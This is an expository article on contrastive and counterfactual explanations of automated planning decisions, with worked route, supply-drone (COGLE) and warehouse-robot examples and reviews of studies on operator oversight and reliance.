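# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of autonomous planning decisions for human operators

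## Plans, alternatives and the operator's decision

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Programs called planners choose routes for supply drones, propose avoidance manoeuvres for ships and draw up schedules for planetary rovers. A human operator usually supervises such a system and can approve, reject or change its plan. A contrastive explanation answers the operator's question "why this plan rather than that one?". A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened under another plan, or what would have had to be different for the planner to choose it. If the explanation arrives before the system acts, the operator can use it to stop or change a bad plan.

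### How a planner chooses a route

For example, a planner might route a van that carries medicine from a depot to a hospital, with a dispatcher as the operator. The planner works with states, actions, constraints and a cost function. A state describes the situation at one moment, which in this example is the junction where the van stands. An action leads from one state to the next, such as a drive along one stretch of road. Constraints forbid certain actions or plans, such as entering a closed road. The cost function gives every plan a score, and the planner searches for the permitted plan with the lowest one.

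Suppose the firm counts one euro of toll as equal to two minutes of driving. The cost of a route is then its driving time in minutes plus twice its toll in euros.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Cost | On the planner's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 | €4 | 28 | open |
| Ring road | 30 | none | 30 | open |
| Hill road | 24 | none | 24 | closed |

The hill road has the lowest score, but a constraint excludes it, so the planner proposes the bridge. The "twice" in the formula is a weight that reflects a judgement about priorities, so no measurement of the roads could show it to be right or wrong. Real missions add more terms to the formula. A planner for military supplies, for example, might take the danger of each place from a risk map and its weights from a mission profile, which sets the mission's goals, limits and priorities. It would still calculate a weighted sum in much the same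 way.

The dispatcher sees only "take the bridge". Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that a plan shows how to reach a goal but not the reasons for the choices in it. They say people want those reasons when the plan differs from what they expected.

### Facts, foils and differences

A dispatcher who asks "why the bridge?" probably had another route in mind, such as the ring road. The system's plan to use the bridge is then the fact, and the alternative of using the ring road is the foil. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies social science research to explainable systems, treats why-questions as contrasts of this kind. An event has many causes, and people choose which ones to mention mainly by looking at the difference between the fact and the foil.

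People often leave the foil unstated, which makes it easy to answer the wrong question. Krarup and colleagues retell a story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks and said he did it because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other things, but not why he robbed anything at all.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton works out what a good answer to a contrastive question must contain. He starts by observing that the same cause can explain an event to one person but not to another. A peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while a World Health Organization official cites the government's failure to store food. They cite different causes because they have different foils. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the failure to store food explains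 why it struck India rather than other countries.

Lipton requires an explanation of "A rather than B" to cite a cause of A that has no counterpart in the case of B. Explaining A and adding that A ruled out B is not enough, because the same explanation would then serve for every foil that A rules out. What explains why Johnson rather than Christie won a race may not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won it. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a better test, which is to cite a cause of A that would not have been a cause of B. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. But the Monash invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had invited him too, and then it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

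The same applies to the van. "The bridge has the lowest cost of any open route" is true whichever foil the dispatcher has in mind, so it does little to help a dispatcher who wondered about one particular road. Mentioning that the bridge route avoids the town centre doesn't help either if the ring road also avoids it.

Lipton leaves open, among other difficulties, what to cite when several differences favour different outcomes. This is normal in planning, as when the bridge is faster but the ring road is cheaper. A planner's choice is easier to explain in this respect than an event such as a famine, because the planner's cost function fixes how much each difference counts. If the bridge saves ten minutes and its higher cost counts as eight, the bridge wins by two. Lipton also concedes that his account works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, whereas a plan's foil is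 by definition something that did not happen. Krarup and colleagues address this by having the planner solve the problem again with the foil as an added requirement, which produces a complete second plan to compare with the original.

Naming a foil also helps because asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened, and there are usually far too many ways for a thing not to happen. A definite foil narrows them down and holds fixed whatever the two cases share. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of causes would include many that the engine needs in order to run, and an owner who removed one of those might end up with a car that does not move. The useful question is why the car is smoking rather than running normally, because the answer points to the repair. An operator who wants to fix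 a plan is in a similar position.

Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes three views on whether scientific explanation is contrastive. One holds that all of it is, another that none of it is, and a third that the dispute is only about language. Explaining plans to operators doesn't require settling this dispute, because questions about plans usually involve a contrast.

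### Three questions about the other plan

A dispatcher who asks "Why the bridge rather than the ring road?" wants the reasons behind the choice. The answer is that the planner gave more weight to the ten minutes saved than to the four euros spent. The dispatcher can then check this reasoning and object to it, for instance because the firm is short of money this month. If the foil is the hill road, the answer is instead that the planner's map shows that road as closed, so time and tolls are irrelevant.

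A dispatcher who asks "What would happen if the van took the ring road?" wants a forecast. In this case, the van would arrive ten minutes later and avoid the toll. The dispatcher can then judge that outcome by standards that the cost function leaves out. For example, arriving ten minutes earlier has no benefit if the hospital pharmacy does not open for another half an hour.

A dispatcher might ask, "What would have to differ for the planner to choose the ring road?" The planner would choose it if the toll rose above €5, if the bridge became more than two minutes slower, or if the firm valued a euro at more than two and a half minutes. These thresholds show how narrow the decision was. A dispatcher who has just heard of a five-minute queue on the bridge has good grounds to overrule the planner. An explanation is hard to act on, though, if it lists such changes without separating those the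 dispatcher may be able to make, such as resetting the value of a euro, from those the dispatcher can only find out about, such as a queue.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, a study of software agents that reason from beliefs and goals, distinguishes contrastive questions, which ask why about something the agent did, from counterfactual questions, which are hypotheticals about something it did not do. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, call both "what if" and "how to" questions counterfactual. A "counterfactual explanation" may therefore predict what would happen under the foil or describe what would have to change for the foil to be chosen, and the first is a poor substitute for the second. A dispatcher who knows only that the ring road takes ten minutes longer cannot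 tell that a short queue would reverse the choice.

### Before the decision and after it

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines the timing of an explanation by whether it comes before, during or after the event it explains. For an operator, the important boundary is the last moment at which they can still change what the system will do. A pre-decision explanation comes before that moment, and a post-decision explanation comes after the choice is final. This boundary can differ from the start of the event. An explanation given when the van is already on the road can still be pre-decision if the turning for the ring road lies ahead.

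Explanations given before a decision help the operator approve, reject or change a plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a commander who uses RADAR, a decision-support system, to plan the response to a fire in Tempe. RADAR proposes a plan that includes steps the commander did not expect, which notify the fire chief at several points, and explains them. The commander agrees that the chief must know before rescuers deploy, but also supplies new information. RADAR then updates its model of the task and produces a new plan before anyone has acted.

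Explanations given after a decision serve other purposes. *XABPs* (2025), on autonomous business processes, lists auditing, debugging and helping users understand outcomes. Assigning responsibility is another. Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. An account of what the vehicle observed and which rules and signs it acted on would give investigators a starting point.

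One system may need to explain both what it did and what it can't do. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. After the rover has turned away from one waypoint and gone to another, its operator can ask why. A safety inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a spot too close to a storage drum. To answer the inspector, the rover evaluates the instruction to go there without carrying it out, then reports the rule that blocks it. The paper illustrates the design with a worked example, but the system had not yet been built.

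An explanation given before a decision helps only if the operator has time to take it in. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), on the supervision of autonomous ships, therefore simulates the traffic forward and explains manoeuvres that still lie ahead. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can delay an operator's own decision at a critical moment.

The operator also needs an available alternative plan and the power to switch to it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight requires causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. An explanation supplies only knowledge, so it cannot make up for what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an intervention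 must be available and viable in the circumstances, which depends on the effort it takes and the consequences of a delay.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how limiting the available actions affects people's decisions and sense of responsibility. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. They saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one. Depending on the group, a support system left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one. People with a single selectable action decided faster and more accurately than the rest, but felt less responsible after a crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not resolve the situation. The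 participants were lay people watching videos, and feeling responsible is not the same as being in control. Still, the result suggests that a "reject" button is of very little use to an operator who has no workable alternative plan.

### Faithful to the planner, true of the world

Suppose the hill road reopened last night but the planner's map still shows it as closed. "The planner ruled out the hill road because it is closed" is then a faithful explanation, because it gives the consideration that determined the plan, even though it is wrong about the road. An explanation can also be true but unfaithful. The screen might give safety as the reason for choosing the bridge, and the bridge may well be the safest route, but the planner's cost function does not include safety.

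I would not be the dispatcher's choice to have either fault, but they do different damage.

A dispatcher who knows about the reopening can spot the mistake in the faithful but false explanation, correct the map and get a route that costs 24 instead of 28. Because the true but unfaithful explanation hides how the planner works, the dispatcher will keep expecting safe routes from a program that doesn't consider safety.

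Leue and colleagues want explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. They grant that only the system models can fully meet this standard, because any model of the surroundings is idealised. A proof can therefore more readily establish that an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning than that it is true of the world. As a practical remedy, Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that their rover show the operator an image of the supposed obstacle along with the explanation, so that the operator can check whether the obstacle is there.

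Faithfulness is limited when an explanation works only from the planner's model. The method of Krarup and colleagues runs with any planner, so it cannot address questions about how a particular planner searched. This matters when a planner returns a suboptimal plan. Experts sometimes name a foil because they think they can improve on such a plan, and the claim that the system's plan has a lower cost may then be false even by the planner's own formula. Computing the foil plan in full is a good safeguard because it allows a direct comparison of the two costs.

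### Measuring whether an explanation helped

Researchers testing explanations measure several outcomes, and improving one does not necessarily improve another. Understanding is the operator's grasp of how the system reached its plan. Researchers often measure it through self-ratings. In Winikoff's questionnaire, for example, people rate statements such as "From the explanation, I know how the autonomous system works." These ratings measure whether people feel they understand, and a stricter test would have them predict what the system will do next. Workload is the mental effort the task demands. An explanation can reduce it by leaving the operator less to check, or increase it by adding more to read.

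Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is what people do with its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish the two because someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it and follow its bad advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept the system's plan when it is right (correct acceptance) and refuse it when it is wrong (correct rejection). Under-reliance is rejecting a good plan, and over-reliance is accepting a bad one. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance in this way. The designs tested, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so their results are a weak guide to how trained operators would behave.

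Studies should report how often people accept good advice separately from how often they reject bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites two earlier experiments in which greater transparency (more information about what the system perceives, intends and predicts) helped people tell good advice from bad. Most of the benefit came from accepting good advice more often, and people also became more inclined to agree with advice in general.

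*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a single score can mislead. The AI system in this experiment gave correct advice in 75% of trials. With the plainest display, people accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice, so they responded appropriately in 61.8% of all trials. The richest display, which added explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of data, raised that total to 66.9%. But people now accepted 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode only 35.4% of the incorrect advice. They had become more willing to agree, which raised the total because the system was usually right. If it had been right only half the time, the same rates would have given totals of 55.8% with the plainest display and 56.4% with the richest.

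## Supply drones: what, why and where explanations

COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) is a research system that explains the behaviour of simulated supply drones to their users. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed it with three universities and the US Army Cyber Institute as part of the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021.

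*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of COGLE in which a drone takes supplies to field units in the mountains. The operator sees a map that highlights risks, next to a written account of why the drone chose its route. The "what" explanation depends on the mission profile, the "why" explanation on counterfactuals, and the "where" explanation on an analysis of the risk map.

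DARPA originally had post-decision explanations in mind. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an operator who sends autonomous systems on a series of missions, hears their behaviour explained in an after-action review and then decides which tasks to delegate in future. One of COGLE's interfaces supported such reviews by tracing a finished flight on a map and dividing it into segments that the system could explain. Another helped users assess risk by letting them examine what the system was competent to do and predict how a mission would go.

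In their review, Hickling and colleagues judge COGLE's pre-decision explanations especially useful, but they give no figures from user tests to support this. The XAI programme planned such tests. Gunning and Aha list four conditions to compare: full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a standard system that cannot explain itself. For COGLE, the participants were to be drone operators and analysts.

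### One route, three explanations

The figures in this constructed example do not come from COGLE. A drone has to reach a unit on the far side of a ridge. Route P goes over a pass and is 10 km long, with an 8% chance of losing the drone. Route V follows a valley and is 14 km long, with a 2% chance of loss. The planner's cost function is the length in kilometres plus k times the risk in percentage points. The mission profile sets k, the number of extra kilometres worth flying to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

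| Profile | k | Cost of P (pass) | Cost of V (valley) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 14 + 1 = 15 | P |
| Cautious | 1 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 14 + 2 = 16 | V |

The two routes are equally good when 10 + 8k = 14 + 2k, or k = 2/3. The valley route is four kilometres longer but has six fewer points of risk, so it is better for anyone willing to fly more than an extra two-thirds of a kilometre to avoid each point.

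Suppose the planner proposes the valley for a cautious mission. A "what" explanation could read: "The drone will take the valley route. This mission uses the cautious profile, in which one point of risk counts as one kilometre." An operator who knows that the unit urgently needs the supplies can switch to the fast profile, and the planner would then choose the pass.

A "why" explanation could read: "The pass is 4 km shorter but 6 points riskier, so it costs 18 and the valley costs 16. The planner would choose the pass if its risk were below 6%, or if k were below 2/3." The first sentence is contrastive and the second is counterfactual. The 6% comes from solving 10 + r = 16. The operator can now adjust k directly instead of switching profiles. Setting k to 0.6 is enough, since the pass then costs 14.8 and the valley 15.2.

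A "where" explanation could highlight the top of the pass on the map and add the message "Most of the risk on route P is here." An operator with better information about that place can correct its entry on the risk map.

### When the risk map is out of date

Now suppose the 8% risk estimate for the pass dates from a storm that has since moved on, and the true risk is 3%. Under the cautious profile, the pass should cost 13, less than the valley's 16. The planner still uses 8%, so it chooses the valley. As with the reopened hill road, all three explanations are faithful to the planner's reasoning, but the route is wrong.

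Here the mistake only causes some extra flying. It would be more serious under the fast profile if the danger had grown. With a true risk of 12%, the pass should have a cost of 16 and the valley 15, but the planner would still send the drone over the pass.

The "what" explanation gives the operator no way to notice either mistake because it omits the risk on the pass. The "why" explanation includes the 6% threshold, which is useful mainly to someone who already doubts the 8%. The "where" explanation is the most likely to prompt a correction, and it would work better if it also gave the date and source of the estimate.

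Stefik (2024), who led the COGLE project, illustrates why such details matter with a story in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*. A technician tries to diagnose a faulty wood stove over the phone, and the customer answers the usual questions. On a visit, the technician finds a fishing weight that the customer had attached to the stove's damper to stop it clinking. When the technician asks why nobody had mentioned it, the customer replies that nobody had asked. Similarly, a drone operator who knows that the storm has passed may have no reason to mention it until they learn that the planner's figure predates the change in the weather.

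A wrong risk estimate is also harder to detect than a wrong entry about a closed road, because nobody can see a probability by looking at the place. Ten flights over the pass will all succeed about 74% of the time if the true risk is 3% per flight, and about 43% of the time if it is 8%, so ten safe flights are only weak evidence that the 8% estimate is too high. Search teams face a related problem with maps of where a missing person might be.

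### Choosing the weights

Someone also has to choose k. Hickling and colleagues describe the drone as having chosen the mission profile. In that case, the "what" explanation may be the operator's first chance to see which priorities the system is using.

People find such weights hard to choose because they cannot easily tell what plan a given set will produce. In *What Impact do my Preferences Have?*, Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson studied this problem for robots that trade off travel time, collisions and intrusions on privacy. They gave seven people with technical or design backgrounds a small map and a set of weights, and asked them to work out the best path with pen and paper. None of them could satisfactorily explain why a path was best unless only one objective counted.

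Part of the difficulty is that k converts risk points into kilometres. At k = 1, a certain loss of the drone (100 points of risk) counts as only as bad as 100 km of extra flying. At k = 0.5, it counts as only as bad as 50 km. An operator who thinks a drone and its cargo are worth far more than that has a good reason to raise k, even in the profile labelled "cautious".

OBJUST, the planning tool that Wohlrab and colleagues built, removes the units by dividing each cost by the lowest achievable cost for that objective. It then applies weights that add up to 1. The division stops an objective with large numbers from dominating the total, but it can also produce surprising results. In the drone example, the lengths become 1 for the pass and 1.4 for the valley, and the risks become 4 and 1. If the operator puts 80% of the weight on length and 20% on risk, the total is 1.6 for the pass and 1.32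 for the valley, so the planner takes the longer route even though length has four times the weight of risk. The planner chooses the pass only if risk gets less than about 12% of the weight.

The same weights can also produce different trade-offs on different maps. With 10% of the weight on risk, the planner chooses the pass, which scores 1.3 against the valley's 1.36 (lower is better). Suppose the map also has a third route that is 40 km long and has a 1% risk. It is far too long to be chosen, but it lowers the minimum risk from 2% to 1%, which doubles the scaled risk of the other two. The pass now scores 1.7 and the valley 1.46, so the planner switches to the valley. A profile that worked well on one mission may therefore express different priorities on the next. A fixed rate such as "one kilometre per point" avoids this problem.

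OBJUST's users set the weights with sliders, comparing two objectives at a time. The tool then shows the best path for those weights next to the best path for each objective alone, with a list of costs and a short text explaining the choice. Seven people tried it while thinking aloud. All seven said comparing paths made the problem less complex, but only four said this of the written contrastive explanation, and two found it unhelpful. Participants explained the planner's choices better after each task.

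Practice could explain some of that improvement, because the study had no control group and several participants had already done similar tasks by hand. Wohlrab and colleagues call it a pilot study. The study also doesn't show whether people ended up with weights that matched their priorities, which is different from understanding what the weights do.

One approach is to ask operators about routes instead of numbers. An operator who prefers the valley to the pass, given their lengths and risks, has revealed a k above 2/3, and choices between other pairs of routes would narrow the range. Experiments with several uncrewed vehicles also ask operators to choose between whole plans, though for other reasons. Inferring k from choices assumes that the operator's priorities fit a weighted sum, and some do not. A commander who will never accept a risk above 5% needs a constraint, because with any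 fixed k the planner would choose a riskier route if the detour around it were long enough.

### A pilot without a cost function

When a planner uses a cost function, its decisions can be explained directly from that formula. COGLE also had to explain a pilot that had no such formula. The developers trained this pilot, a neural network, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which earn the most reward. The network has no part labelled as the weight on risk.

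In *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues describe this pilot flying a different supply mission, bringing food, water, first aid or communications equipment to lost hikers. The network flew a simulated fixed-wing drone to a hiker already visible on the map and dropped the packages. Ordinary programs handled the loading, the search and the flight home. At each step, the network either dropped a package or chose one of five directions and whether to climb, descend or stay level. It did reasonably well, but sometimes took a bizarre path or circled the hiker many times before the drop.

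To explain such behaviour, the team built a second model that imitates the pilot. They recorded the pilot's decisions in terms a person would understand, such as the height of the obstacles in each direction, and stored these records as memories in ACT-R, a computational theory of human cognition. Given a new situation, the model retrieves similar memories and blends their actions to estimate what the pilot will do. In the simplest case, the estimate is a weighted average, V = Σ Pᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the action in memory i and Pᵢ is the probability of retrieving that memory.

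The salience of a feature is its influence on the decision. The team calculates it as the derivative of V with respect to that feature, or how much the estimate would shift if the feature changed slightly. In one example, trees blocked four of the drone's five directions. The blocked directions had high salience and the open one low. The team had not expected this and interpreted it as a sign that the pilot was avoiding danger rather than heading for safety.

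The method's value is clearer in a test on a package loader that the team had deliberately made faulty. The loader always packed food and communications equipment and never packed water, whatever the hiker needed. In one case, the hiker needed food and first aid but no water, and the model correctly predicted that the loader would pack no water. The salience of every feature for that decision was zero, including the hiker's need for water, so although the decision suited this hiker, the loader would have made the same one for a hiker who needed water. An operator could learn this before sending the drone to such a hiker.

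Unlike the explanations in the two-route example, these are faithful to the pilot only if the pilot uses the same features as the imitation, because salience describes the imitation. Somers and colleagues assumed that their pilot responded to the height of objects and not to what the objects were. If it responded instead to the colour of the vegetation, and taller plants were darker, the imitation could predict the pilot's moves well, but the explanations would be wrong about the reasons for them.

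Blending can also mislead. The team numbered the possible moves and averaged the numbers. In the forest example the average was 6.8, which rounded to a sensible move. But if a pilot passes an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, the average could be a move straight toward the obstacle.

Both the pilot and its imitation also depend on past experience. XAITK's *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, a page from the XAI programme's software toolkit, describes the memory model as a form of nearest-neighbour method with the usual limitations. For example, it has little relevant experience to use when a situation resembles nothing in its memory. *Learning-enabled collaborative intelligence in search and rescue robotics* similarly concludes that learned controllers are most reliable when the real environment resembles the training simulation, which is rarely guaranteed in a real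 disaster.

The "common ground" in COGLE's name refers to a shared set of concepts for people and machines. *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2021) proposes modelling the user in the same way as the pilot, so that the two models can be compared. According to XAITK, the differences can indicate whether the user needs an explanation and help tailor it. The only application described on the toolkit page is to a simple grid-based game.

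An operator who discovers a fault in a learned pilot has no equivalent of k to adjust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists a COGLE module that would let test pilots refine and train the system. Retraining could improve later missions, but an operator with a drone waiting on the runway would have to change the drone's task, use another pilot or keep it on the ground.

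## Asking a planner why it did not choose another plan

In the supply-drone example, the operator could compare two routes because both were already on the map. A plan with many interlocking actions rarely comes with an alternative to compare it to. Someone who objects to one step has to work out how everything after it would change, which can be as hard as the original planning problem. Krarup and colleagues have the planner do this work. They first studied what people ask about plans, then built a program that answers the most common kinds of question by planning again.

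### What people ask about a plan

In the first study, 15 people with no background in planning watched animations of three plans. One showed a family of five crossing a river under rules about who could sail the boat, another showed trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and the third showed a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants watched each animation until they had no new questions. They wrote down 168 questions: 157 why-questions, six what-questions and five how-questions.

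Six of the why-questions were not about the plan. One participant, for example, asked, "Why am I still expecting the AI to make a human logical decision?" The researchers sorted the other 151 into seven types. The examples in this table come from a small warehouse mission, described below, in which two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between shelves.

| Type of question | Example | Number asked |
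|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than left out? | Why does Tom drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | Why does Tom prepare shelf 6 rather than load the pallet there? | 35 |
| Why is this action missing, rather than in the plan? | Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | 17 |
| Why does this action come before that one, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | Why does Jerry deliver pallet 1 before pallet 2? | 10 |
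| Why does this action fall outside a period, rather than only inside it? | Why does Jerry unload pallet 2 at minute 18.5, rather than only between minutes 11 and 13? | 6 |
| Why does this action happen now, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | Why does Tom prepare shelf 1 at minute 8, rather than at least eight minutes later? | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen within a period? | Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13? | 2 |

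Krarup and colleagues conclude that 90% of the questions were contrastive, but this figure depends on reading a plain "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?". Only 35 questions named another action as the foil. For example, one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Most participants seem to have objected to a step without having a replacement in mind.

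The share of why-questions also depends on the setting. Krarup and colleagues mention a study of people assessing a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, in which more than 70% of the questions were "what" questions, mostly meant to uncover hidden information about the state of the game. They also describe an automated drilling system whose users asked mainly about the planner's model during early development, and about particular actions only once they trusted the model. An operator who is new to a system may therefore need other kinds of explanation before "why not B?" becomes useful.

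### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues call their method model restriction. Suppose a user wants to know why the plan has Tom drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2. The user picks the type of question from a menu and fills in the action. The program turns the question into a constraint, here that the plan must not contain this drive, and rewrites the planning model so that only plans that obey the constraint count as solutions. The same planner solves the rewritten problem, and a separate checker confirms that the new plan also works in the original model. The screen shows the two plans side by side with their costs, and colours mark the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled.

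The compilation needs a workaround because PDDL2.1, the standard language in which the researchers write their models, has no construct for banning an action. They instead add a fact that serves as a marker. To ban an action, they make the marker true at the start, have the action make it false, and require it in the goal, so that any plan containing the action fails to reach the goal. To force an action into the plan, they have the action make the marker true and require it in the goal. For a question about timing, they give the action a condition that holds only within the chosen period. To replace an action at a particular point, they follow the original plan up to that point, apply the user's action, and have the planner plan again from the resulting state.

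In their notation, Π is the planning model, φ is the constraint, and Π × φ is the restricted model. Every plan for Π × φ is a plan for Π that satisfies φ, so the best plan for Π × φ cannot be better than the best plan for Π.

Users can keep asking questions, adding each new constraint either to the earlier ones or to the original model. The questions form a tree that users can explore in any order. This exchange is called "plan negotiation" in the 2021 preprint and "iterative plan exploration" in the journal version. It may end with the user accepting the original plan or one of the new ones, or rejecting them all. The program has no record of what the user believes or prefers, so it cannot determine which of these has happened.

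### A warehouse mission in two rounds

The warehouse has six shelves in a ring. Driving takes 4 minutes between shelves 1 and 2, 8 between 2 and 3, 5 between 3 and 4, 1 between 4 and 5, 3 between 5 and 6, and 4 between 6 and 1. Pallet 1 is at shelf 3 and has to go to shelf 6. Pallet 2 is at shelf 6 and has to go to shelf 1. Jerry starts at shelf 3 and Tom starts at shelf 5. Loading a pallet takes 2 minutes and unloading it takes 1.5.

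Three rules make the problem harder than it looks. A robot must spend a minute preparing a shelf before a pallet can go onto it. A robot carrying a pallet cannot prepare a shelf. Two robots cannot be at the same shelf at once.

The planner minimizes total duration, and its best plan takes 20 minutes. Oddly, in this plan Tom reaches shelf 6, right next to pallet 2, at minute 3 but leaves without the pallet.

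In the first round, the user asks why Tom prepares shelf 6 at minute 3 rather than loading pallet 2. The program keeps the first three minutes of the plan, puts the pallet on Tom and finds that the goal can no longer be reached, because both robots are carrying pallets, no shelf is ready to receive one, and neither robot can prepare a shelf.

In the second round, the user stops specifying minute 3 and asks why Tom doesn't load pallet 2 at any point. This time the planner finds a plan. The table gives the starting time of each action, rounded to the nearest half minute.

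| | Original plan | Plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0: drives to shelf 6<br>3: prepares shelf 6<br>4: drives to shelf 1<br>8: prepares shelf 1<br>9: drives to shelf 2, out of the way | 0: drives to shelf 6<br>3: prepares shelf 6<br>4: drives to shelf 1<br>8: prepares shelf 1<br>9: drives back to shelf 6<br>13: loads pallet 2<br>15: drives to shelf 1<br>19: unloads pallet 2 |
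| Jerry | 0: loads pallet 1<br>2: drives to shelf 5<br>8: drives to shelf 6<br>11: unloads pallet 1<br>12.5: loads pallet 2<br>14.5: drives to shelf 1<br>18.5: unloads pallet 2 | 0: loads pallet 1<br>2: drives to shelf 5<br>8: waits there<br>19: drives to shelf 6<br>22: unloads pallet 1 |
| Finished | 20 | 23.5 |

Tom can deliver pallet 2, but only after preparing both shelves and coming back for it. Jerry has to wait 11 minutes until shelf 6 is free. The user can now judge whether 3.5 minutes matter. Someone who knows that Jerry's battery is low might still prefer the second plan, because in that plan Jerry carries one pallet instead of two and never drives to shelf 1.

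### The time it takes to answer

An operator may not be able to wait long for a second plan. Krarup and colleagues measured the delay on 12 problems from international planning competitions, involving the schedule of a space-station crew, crates in depots and lifts in buildings. They generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, 840 in all, and usually gave the planner three minutes per question. The median question added less than four seconds to the time the planner needed for a first plan.

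That median leaves out 86 questions, about one in ten, for which the planner found no plan in time. Banning an action caused 30 of these failures in 120 attempts. In a short plan, the banned action may have been essential, leaving no plan to find. The effect on planning time also varied widely. One question added 117 seconds, while another cut a 245-second search to almost nothing. A constraint can shorten the search by steering the planner away from unpromising options.

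The researchers then asked up to 12 random questions in a row about each of 30 problems, with five minutes of planning time for each. The planner handled all 12 questions on 20 of the problems. On three problems, it failed by the fifth question, which is about as many as people asked in the second user study. Failures usually came from one difficult constraint rather than the build-up of many.

### Did the comparison help?

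In that second study, 20 volunteers, many of them engineers, software developers or students, used the program to understand the warehouse plan. All could ask questions and see the new plans. Ten saw the differences and costs highlighted, while the other ten saw only the two plans side by side. The group with highlighting asked an average of 5.1 questions and spent 24.2 minutes on the task, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes for the other group. Participants also rated statements about how satisfying the explanations were. The group with highlighting typically answered "somewhat agree" and the other group "neutral".

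The researchers report t = 5.57 and p ≈ 0.0000001. With 20 people, that value of t would give a p-value nearer 0.00003, so the test probably counted every rating as an independent observation even though each person gave several. The difference would be convincing either way. But both groups could ask contrastive questions, so the study shows that people like highlighted differences without showing whether asking the questions helps. The researchers also measured only satisfaction, and did not test whether participants could predict the planner's choices or spot a bad plan.

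In their comments, participants said they found the comparisons useful but also wanted reasons. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

### When the second plan misleads

A planner can satisfy a constraint without doing what the user had in mind. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the program, gives an example from the same warehouse. The user asks why Tom leaves shelf 6 at minute 4, after preparing it, rather than picking up pallet 2. In the planner's answer, Tom loads the pallet at minute 4, puts it back on the same shelf at minute 6 and then carries on as before. This plan takes 23.5 minutes, the same to the nearest half-minute as the plan in which Tom delivers the pallet, so minimising duration alone does not favour the useful answer.

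Krarup and colleagues tried to close this loophole with a stricter compilation that requires the user's action to contribute to the goal. They tested it on the question of why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4. Under the ordinary constraint, the planner returned a 23-minute plan in which Tom prepares shelf 4 but nobody uses it. Under the strict one, it returned a 29-minute plan in which Tom carries pallet 1 to shelf 4, puts it down and picks it up again. The preparation is necessary in this plan only because of that pointless stop. The researchers leave a full solution to future work and doubt whether every user wants one, since some may only be checking whether the plan has room for an extra action.

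The new plan may also differ from the old one in ways the user never asked about. When the user asks why Jerry delivers pallet 1 before pallet 2, the answer is a 27.5-minute plan in which Jerry does not deliver pallet 1 at all. Jerry drives round the ring the other way to prepare shelf 1 and fetch pallet 2, while Tom goes to shelf 3 for pallet 1. The constraint stops Jerry from delivering pallet 1 first, and the planner satisfies it by giving that job to Tom. The extra 7.5 minutes therefore do not show how much longer the plan would take if Jerry made the same two deliveries in reverse order. To find that out, the user would have to add a constraint that Jerry must make both.

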